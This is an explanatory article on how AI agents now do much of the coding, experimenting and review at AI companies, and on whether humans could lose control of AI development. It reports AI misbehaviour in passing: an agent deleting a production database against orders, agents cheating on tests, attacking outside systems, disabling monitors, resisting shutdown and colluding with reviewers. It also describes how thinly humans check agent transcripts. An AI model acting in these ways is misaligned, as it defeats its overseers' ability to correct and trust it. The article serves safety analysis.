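# Loss of human control as AI systems take over coding and research

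## What would it mean to lose control of AI that builds AI?

People who study AI risk use "loss of control" to mean a situation in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system and its effects, for a time or permanently. This might happen in several ways, one of which starts with AI companies deliberately using their existing AI systems to help build the next ones, as they already do. These systems write code, run experiments and check results, and the companies plan to hand over more of the work. Some researchers, and by 2026 some of the companies too, argue that this could lead people to lose control of how AI develops, even if nobody wants that and no machine turns hostile.

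### From predicting text to doing a job

Most of these systems are built on a language model, a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers (the weights) to turn an input text into a guess about what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers make one. They first gather and clean an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet. In the next stage, pre-training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment). An algorithm compares this guess with the word that followed and adjusts the weights so that the right word would have received a higher probability. The adjustments aim to reduce a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the right word. The penalty is close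 to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards 0. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens of thousands of chips or more. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal about the world and about programming, since such knowledge helps in guessing the next word, but it has no particular tendency to be useful.

That tendency comes from post-training, and above all from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward can reflect which answers people prefer or, where the task allows, come from an automatic check. In programming, for instance, the model writes a function, a set of tests runs, and the reward might be 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Nobody tells the model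 how to pass. Whatever it did on the successful attempts becomes more likely, including anything nobody looked at. Many models also learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer.

Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed". He describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

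An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. A language model on its own only produces text, so developers wrap it in software that can act on that text. The model writes a command, the software executes it (for example, by running a program or opening a file) and returns the output as text, and the model writes the next command. This loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it.

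Agents are well suited to AI research and development (AI R&D) because most of that work happens on a computer. AI R&D includes everything that goes into producing a new AI system: collecting data, writing the training code, running experiments, carrying out the large training runs, evaluating the model (testing what it can do and how it tends to behave), and deciding whether to release it. A release can be internal, meaning that the company's own staff and agents work with a model that the public cannot use.

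*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses "Handoff" to mean delegating AI development to AI agents. The paper comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI safety and tests the monitoring tools of AI companies. It describes companies delegating execution first, then review, then decisions such as which experiments to run and whether to deploy a model. Even execution lets agents help determine what the next model learns, because it includes generating and filtering training data and supplying the reward in post-training. Pachocki likewise notes that when OpenAI trains a model to behave well, another AI usually judges its behaviour.

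### What counts as losing control

Loss of control has no agreed definition. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, from Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that, read literally, this already happens whenever an agent cheats on a test. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report used a much narrower definition, which required "no clear path to regaining control", but left it unclear whether a case with a very costly recovery would count as loss of control. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, includes such cases by requiring that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the newer wording for emergency planning because that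 wording reserves the term for catastrophes.

Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees. The mildest is deviation, where an AI system departs from what people intended and does some harm, but people can stop it easily and cheaply. Their example is a coding agent that deleted an entire production database although its user had told it to change nothing. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, but people eventually contain it. In one scenario they take from the literature, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports can barely operate, and recovery is slow because the system resists removal even after people take machines offline. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, and the example is human extinction.

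Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapt from a US government threshold for national-level events. They do not count anything below it as loss of control proper. They searched 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to put a cost on. Eight were bounded and four ended in extinction.

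The scale has a weakness that matters a good deal for AI that builds AI. It is meant to measure both how severe an event is and how hard the harm is to interrupt, but Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both, so the scale cannot rate an event high on one and low on the other. A hidden flaw that each new model inherits from the last might be extremely hard to remove, yet have caused no economic damage so far. Stix and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty, calling loss of control a "creeping problem" in which it may be impossible to say when control was lost. Pistillo and colleagues already describe a series of incidents in 2026, in which agents attacked outside organisations' systems, as bounded loss of control, but they give no cost estimate to compare with the $1.4 billion.

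People may cede control of AI passively, by delegating decisions until they can no longer follow them. An AI system may also actively undermine control, by concealing what it does, disabling a monitor or resisting shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both forms. Bengio and colleagues restrict their chapter on the subject to the active form. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), which grades 19 experimental studies, does the same. The worry about AI R&D involves both forms, because people who choose to stop checking may then fail to notice a system that is undermining their control. The chapter and the review therefore each assess only part of that worry.

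Uuk and colleagues distinguish alignment from control. A system is aligned with its developers if it robustly pursues the objectives they intend, and misaligned if it pursues others. Alignment is enough for control, but good safeguards may also keep a misaligned system under control. Finding a misaligned model therefore does not show that people have lost control of it. They lose control only if oversight, meaning their ability to understand, judge and correct what the system does, also fails.

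### Machines that design machines

The idea of machines taking control from humans is much older than AI. Samuel Butler wrote about it in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and Alan Turing cited the book when he raised the same possibility in a piece published after his death.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the idea its modern form in his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough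 to tell them how to keep it under control. He mentioned that condition only briefly, but it has since become the main subject of discussion.

The process Good described is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. Pistillo and colleagues argue that control is at stake even before this process begins, and they seem to be right. In a company where people still choose every research project, an agent might write the program that filters the next model's training data. The program might have a flaw that makes the next model worse at reporting its own mistakes, and the agent that reviews the program might let it through. After only one generation, and without any explosion, the people in charge would unknowingly rely on reports they should not trust. Such a lapse would still be a long way from catastrophe, but it shows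 that oversight can weaken before AI systems improve themselves recursively.

Recursive self-improvement would speed up AI progress. Some researchers hypothesise that it could compress several years of progress into one, which would leave people far less time to find and fix a flaw. But people could still be involved in a weaker form of it, so recursive self-improvement need not mean that they have lost control. Pachocki thinks AI becomes very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses people at enough things, whereas the machine Good described surpassed them at everything.

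The companies now say much of this themselves. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* states the general principle that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems, those far beyond human ability, without being able to align and control them. In June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, warned that full recursive self-improvement risks humans losing control of AI systems, according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Soon Design Its Own Successor, Raising Control Concerns* (2026). OpenAI has warned, in a passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote, that people could be "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that the technology could move too fast for people to follow or intervene.

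In an essay from the same month, Pachocki says he believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He also says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

These warnings deserve some weight because the people making them can see systems that outsiders cannot. But their companies also raise money on the promise of extremely powerful AI, and Open Magazine's report on Anthropic's warning mentions that the company had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. Still, calling for a slowdown seems unlikely to help sell shares. Whatever the motive, a warning is only evidence of what insiders expect, and we still need an argument for why they would be right.

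### The argument in six premises

Put as plainly as possible, the argument runs like this:

1. AI systems do more and more of the work of AI R&D.
2. Checking follows the work. People cannot read everything that thousands of fast agents produce, so companies have other AI systems review it and look at a small selection themselves.
3. The objectives that people give AI systems, whether instructions, test scores or rewards, are proxies: measurable stand-ins that capture only part of what people want.
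4. Training on such proxies can instil aims that diverge from the intended ones, and the divergence may not show in the situations that developers test.
5. Faults that nobody detects, whether in code, data, rewards or the agents' own aims, reach successor systems, which then help to build and check the systems after them.
6. Eventually correction fails. People do not see what has gone wrong, or they see it and cannot put it right at a bearable cost.

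None of this requires malice or consciousness. Saying that a system has an "aim" means only that its behaviour keeps steering towards a certain result when circumstances change. Bengio and colleagues define even deception by outputs and effects, without assuming anything about whether an AI system has experiences. "Power-seeking", a common term in this literature, is less sinister than it sounds. More computing time and continued access help an agent with almost any task, and it can't finish a task if it is switched off. Keeping access and avoiding shutdown are therefore instrumental goals, which means they are useful for many different ends, and an agent might pursue them just to get a better test score.

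Stix and colleagues list ordinary malfunctions alongside misalignment as possible triggers of loss of control, so a company with perfectly aligned agents would still have to worry about bugs. But a bug does not try to avoid correction, which is why premise 4 makes the argument much more serious.

There is a gap between premises 2 and 5. Checking does not necessarily get worse when AI systems do it, since an AI reviewer can read every line without getting bored. The argument also depends on the claim that AI reviewers tend to miss the mistakes of the agents they review. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that reviewers and agents may share blind spots, or even collude. If this is wrong, handing review over to AI systems could make AI R&D safer, and the argument would be much weaker.

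The conclusion also depends on all six premises. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up with about a 53% chance that all six are true. At 70% each, the figure is about 12%. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic, and they concern only this route to loss of control. Small differences in how people judge the individual premises can therefore produce large differences in how worried they are.

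Some of these steps are more doubtful than others, though. The claims about work, checking and proxies describe the present. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of what agents do inside the leading companies. The claim that objectives are imperfect proxies is hardly controversial. Bengio and colleagues observe that predicting the next word only partly coincides with giving people accurate and helpful information. How far the delegation will go is still a forecast. People still set the broad direction of research and make the release decisions, but Pistillo and colleagues read the companies' statements as pointing to a complete handoff in 2027 or 2028.

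The cautious form of premise 4, that training *can* produce diverging aims, is a claim about today. It is harder to tell whether training has given the leading models such aims in a way that lasts across situations. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", and they rate the evidence that systems learn unintended goals the same. The grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting its findings to carry over to real use, and the models in them date from mid-2025 or earlier.

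AI agents already prepare data and supply rewards for new models, so misalignment could pass from one model to the next through these channels. Pistillo and colleagues hypothesize a "misalignment cycle" in which each generation takes on the misalignment of the one before and is also more capable.

The claim that correction will eventually fail is purely a forecast, and experts disagree about it more than about any other part of the argument. Some expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, as the group defined it, because those systems failed at long tasks and could not reliably keep themselves running against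 opposition. The group also found that the relevant abilities were improving. Its judgement is now most of a year old and does not cover the models that AI companies have since put to work on AI R&D.

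## How much of AI development do AI systems do now?

AI agents now write most of Anthropic's code, and at OpenAI they work several times as many hours as the researchers do. These are the companies' own accounts, although an outside group that spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data broadly supports Anthropic's account. It is much harder to tell how well the agents do the work, or how much faster AI improves as a result.

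### Six levels of automation

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has proposed a scale for rating how independently AI does each task in AI R&D, with six automation levels from AL0 to AL5. One such task might be testing whether a model learns better from data without duplicate documents. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to adopt the scale.

At AL0 the researcher writes the program that finds duplicates, trains one small model on the cleaned data and another on the original data, and compares the two, all without AI. AL1 and AL2 lie between this and real collaboration, so an AI model might explain an error message or draft a short function. At AL3, which Anthropic calls "AI collaborates", agents do large parts of the work under close direction. One agent might write the duplicate-finder and another might launch the training runs, but the researcher decides how similar two documents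 must be to count as duplicates, and combines the agents' work. At AL4, "AI leads", the researcher asks whether removing duplicates helps. An agent does most of the job from start to finish, while the researcher supervises, corrects it and approves the result. AL5 is full autonomy.

The step from AL3 to AL4 seems especially important for oversight. An agent that leads the task will probably decide for itself what counts as a duplicate, and a researcher who looks only at the final comparison may never learn that this choice determined the answer. But the scale measures only how independently an agent works, not how well it does the task or how important the task is. A company could hand over a thousand minor experiments and still keep the most important decision for itself.

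### What the companies count

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent. By November 2026 it had passed 90%. Anthropic also says about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August.

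On the automation scale, Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It rates more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above, and found that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work that it measured. That leaves at least 64% at AL3, where people and agents collaborate but people still direct the agents closely.

These figures are averages over the whole company, and Pistillo and colleagues point out that they might hide a line of research in which agents lead every task, even if people take part in most of the company's work. That line would be improving AI more or less automatically but would barely affect the company-wide figure. Knowing whether such lines exist would help in assessing the risk of losing control, but Anthropic has published only company-wide figures.

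Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than its researchers worked, according to the company's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. By November the figure was 5.7. This shows how heavily researchers use agents, but an agent that spends all night on a failed fix adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in the same time.

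In the same September report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

According to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the share of tasks that agents completed by themselves rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, so agents still fail about two thirds of these longer tasks unless someone steps in. The intern milestone is still real, because the September claim covered only success "under human direction" and set no minimum success rate, but it is more modest than the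 word "intern" might suggest. In the six months to July, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

Success also varies widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. TechRadar also mentions that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A scheme in which people only glance at the result could miss these mistakes.

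Anthropic reports much higher success rates. Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points from six months before. The two companies use different tasks and sort them differently, so the figures don't show that Claude is twice as good as OpenAI's agents. Both companies also use AI to judge the results. At Anthropic, a Claude model decides whether the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. At OpenAI, an AI classifier estimates how hard each task was and whether the agent succeeded, and the company leaves out cases with unclear outcomes. A judge that shares the agents' blind spots will count some failures as successes, and nobody outside the companies can tell how many. The rates also depend on which tasks people choose to hand over, so they can change even if the models stay the same.

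### More code and faster research

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much research gets done. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". When code takes less effort to write, people write a lot that they would not have bothered with before. For this reason, a writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. Models have improved since, so the guess may now be too low, but the reasoning still holds.

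Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic also says the work would not otherwise have been done, so although the fixes were useful, the company presumably valued them at less than four years of an engineer's time.

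There is also a limit to what faster coding can achieve by itself. Suppose coding takes up a share p of a researcher's time and AI makes that part s times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Amdahl's law, from computer design, describes how speeding up one part of a job limits the gain for the whole. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job gets done only about 1.8 times as fast, and no improvement in coding could bring that above 2. This calculation holds only if researchers keep doing the same mix of work. Someone who can get code with almost no effort might try five versions of an idea instead of arguing about which one to try, and the gain could then be larger.

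Researchers' estimates of their own productivity vary a lot. Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that 60 people with agents are worth at least as much as 100 without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The trade is hypothetical, but OpenAI's question is more revealing because giving up colleagues is easier to imagine concretely than working four times as fast.

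A fourfold gain in productivity would not make progress four times as fast, because AI research also needs computing power ("compute"). Researchers who have ideas faster still have to wait for chips to test them on. How much this matters is disputed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an estimate by Anthropic that the observed gain would have to be roughly ten times larger for overall progress to double. Redwood's author is very sceptical of this estimate, and guesses that progress would double once people worked about five times as fast. The author believes that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the figure at about eight.

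If progress grows as a fixed power of the speed of labour, the fourfold gain from the poll would make progress about 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's guess and 1.6 times as fast on the AI Futures figure. It would be only about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate, which requires a fortyfold gain to double the pace of progress. So people who accept the poll could still disagree about whether AI R&D is speeding up slightly or a great deal. It seems better to measure progress directly, as METR tried to do.

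### METR's two assessments of Anthropic

METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates what AI models can do and what risks they pose. It takes no payment from AI companies for this work, although they give it access to their models.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. METR published a review of this part of the report in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. Much of the argument rested on a survey of employees about how they used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own earlier research had shown that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to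 such questions.

The argument had a more basic flaw. Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated R&D, but AI could substantially speed up AI R&D, and so add to the danger, long before that point. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, such as Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

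METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Since Opus 4.6 was released, METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not do R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated R&D in any of them. So Anthropic had reached the right conclusion with a poor argument. That is still a concern, because a company that argues this way might not notice when the risk is no longer very low.

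From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked with internal data at Anthropic, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed employees. They wanted to find out how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the increase was due to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result from METR's report of 5 November. The result is based on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines benchmark scores into one measure of capability. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

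Drawing on more than this index, METR also judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025. It considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace possible, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. If we apply that share to the index, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and at about 1.7 times if AI had been the only change.

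Most of AI's contribution to AI development came through people who used it as an assistant. METR found that agents working fully autonomously had contributed little so far, though it saw some signs that they would soon contribute more. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, because they had answered quickly and without much thought, and because making one person faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

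The index consists of tasks whose results are easy to check. AI may be improving faster at those than at other tasks, in which case 1.9 is too high. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. These problems don't eliminate the acceleration, since even the bottom of METR's wide range is above 1, but the doubling is not an established fact.

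Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that in September the company put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, without claiming a doubling, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document describing the model and its tests). Anthropic put it at 1.7 in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5. METR explained that its figure was higher than 1.7 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. All three estimates fit within METR's confidence interval, so they seem more like successive noisy measurements of a rising number than a contradiction.

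Judging by published models alone, one can plausibly argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. That argument is much harder to defend when internal models are included. Outsiders who follow public releases may therefore recognise an acceleration only months after it has begun.

METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version of it, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In early November, the company said in a document for its planned stock-market listing that it might soon meet this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks her colleagues' findings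 show that it already has. The answer depends partly on how much of the acceleration is due to AI, which is what METR was least sure about.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and its redactions included the analysis of what might hold progress back. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but said it had no confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but conceded that the public has to take its word for more than is ideal. Pistillo and colleagues add that METR had planned to verify how much compute Anthropic devotes to safety, but this part was dropped midway.

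Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable point, but an uncomfortable one, because it means that the more AI speeds up research, the stronger the case becomes for hiding the evidence. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

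### What people still decide

If agents already do most of the coding, it matters a good deal whether they can also take over the judgement. Anthropic has tested this in several ways, and the results are impressive but easy to overinterpret.

In the simplest test, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Mythos Preview's result is far beyond human performance, but the model was given the goal and could be scored by timing the code.

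In a more ambitious test, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that they managed to close:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, closing 23% of the gap would mean reaching about 65 points, and closing 97% would mean about 79. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using compute that cost about $18,000, and they designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Few research questions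 have a floor, a ceiling and a scoring formula, and it is unclear how well the agents would have done without them.

Anthropic has also tried to measure Claude's judgement in the middle of a project. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then compared Claude's suggestion with what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5 had the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, the best model in April 2026, did 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had erred, beating the researcher half the time is weak evidence of good judgement. The improvement between the two models is more informative, though a Claude model was again the judge.

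In everyday work, people still make the high-level decisions. At OpenAI, they set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents write. Anthropic says its people also still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training without people.

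Anthropic argues that automating the rest of research matters even if people still make these choices. Breakthroughs in AI arrive years apart, it says, and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. Each researcher will therefore be able to steer far more work than before, even if agents never acquire good judgement. This seems right about speed, and METR's results support it, since they show a large acceleration with people still in charge. But it also makes control harder, because a researcher who steers ten times as much work has a tenth of the attention for each piece.

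*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes what OpenAI's staff said about the origins of two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Post-training and safety staff credited people with all the main ideas. Some pre-training staff said they had developed certain solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Another pre-training researcher claimed to still be better than the agents at telling which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all confident that this would remain true for long.

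## Why does checking pass from people to AI systems?

People at OpenAI and Anthropic still make the most important decisions about research, but they see a shrinking share of the work those decisions are based on. Pistillo and colleagues divide Handoff into execution, review and decisions, and companies have delegated much more of the execution and review than of the decisions.

### Execution, review and decisions

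Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the leading companies are close to handing off execution to AI completely. This seems a little too strong, since people at Anthropic still closely direct most of the work, though they do very little of it without AI.

Review covers two jobs. One is to watch for harmful or unwanted behaviour, such as an agent trying to get around a restriction. AI companies mostly leave this to monitors, which are AI systems that read the activity of other AI systems and flag what looks wrong. The other is to check quality, such as whether a plan makes sense or a program does what it should. AI companies publish figures mainly about monitoring, so the best numbers on quality checks come from ordinary software firms and open-source projects.

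Decisions also come in two kinds. Setting direction means choosing which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorisation means approving steps where a mistake would be damaging or hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run, deploying a model or weakening the oversight of agents. Agents already choose many experiments, but chief scientists, chief executives and other senior staff still authorise the big steps. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must review and approve certain decisions as agents take on more work, but has not said which ones.

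It is hard to keep the decisions separate from the rest of the work, though. Agents also create many of the scenarios that companies use to test new models, and they filter, analyse and summarise the results. An executive who decides whether to release a model therefore relies on an account that AI systems largely prepared. The executive still has the final say, but other people may have checked very little of that account.

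### The cost of waiting for people

A company might hand review over to AI systems without believing that they are better at it, simply because people are slow. Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster coding can speed up research, also describes the pressure on whatever work people keep. Suppose people keep a share h of the original work and agents do the rest ten times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

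1 / (h + (1 − h)/10).

For a job that would take people 100 hours by themselves, this gives:

| Share people keep | Hours people take | Hours agents take | Total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 8 | 28 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 5% | 5 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If a job used to take people 100 hours and agents work ten times as fast, then leaving 20 hours of the work to people cuts the total to 28 hours, a speed-up of 3.6. People account for 71% of that time. Handing ten of their hours to agents raises the speed-up to 5.3, and handing over five more raises it to 6.9, so each hour in the second step adds almost twice as much as each hour in the first. The more a company has automated, the more it gains from automating each remaining hour, and careful human review is likely to be a large part of what remains.

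Anthropic has predicted that human review will become "the bottleneck to AI development" if people cannot keep up with the code that Claude generates (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). It has also reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. This is partly because someone who runs ten sessions at once will leave most of them waiting. Idle sessions cost little, so the waste is smaller than the figure suggests.

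The table assumes that work stops until people have done their part, but companies can often avoid this delay. A person can review one experiment while the next is running, or agents can carry on and let someone check their work later. OpenAI's monitors reportedly read a session within 30 minutes of its end, and Anthropic's human reviewers almost always review a transcript within a week. Checking afterwards barely slows the research, but by then an agent may have done damage, or other agents may have built on its mistakes. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

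Competition makes it harder for AI companies to wait for human review. They expect that an early lead could compound once models help build their successors, so a company that insists on human approval for every step might fall behind for good. A company could still decide that human review is worth the slower pace, but it would have to keep making that choice as it risked falling further behind.

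Even a company willing to wait for human review couldn't have people read everything its AI agents wrote. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) imagines 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand researchers reading 40 hours a week could get through about 100 million words a day, so the agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much as the researchers could read.

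Lermen's figure of 1,000 tokens per second is probably much too high for agents that run programs and wait for the results. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and these agents generated 130 billion tokens. That is about 41 tokens per second for each agent. At that speed, Lermen's agents would still write about 400 times as much as his thousand readers could read, so people could not check everything by reading it.

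Nobody had to read all 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes work to find out whether the proof was correct, because a computer verified the result. Most AI R&D has no such check. A program can confirm that a proof follows the rules of logic, but it is much harder to write one that confirms that a training set is free of subtle flaws, or that an experiment supports the conclusion an agent drew from it.

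Academic publishing has run into the same problem. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) observes that one author can now generate more plausible papers in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. He expects that AI will end up reviewing what AI writes, though journals and conferences have so far mostly used AI to help people decide faster. His prediction requires only that text is quicker to write than to read, not that any company is racing to build better AI.

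### From 100,000 flags to 50 transcripts

According to figures Anthropic has published, its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, which are records of what agents wrote and did. Other AI systems filter out likely false alarms and summarise what remains. Human safety reviewers then read about 50 transcripts, or roughly one for every 2,000 flagged.

Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but it says the monitors flag one or two in every thousand. Pistillo and colleagues infer from this that there are between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week. People would then read between one in a million and one in two million. The estimate combines separate disclosures that might not cover exactly the same period or count things the same way, and it applies only to Anthropic's most-used internal platform. It could easily be off by a factor of a few, but people would still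 be reading only a tiny fraction of the transcripts. OpenAI's reports imply that it escalated between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its agents' internal coding sessions for review.

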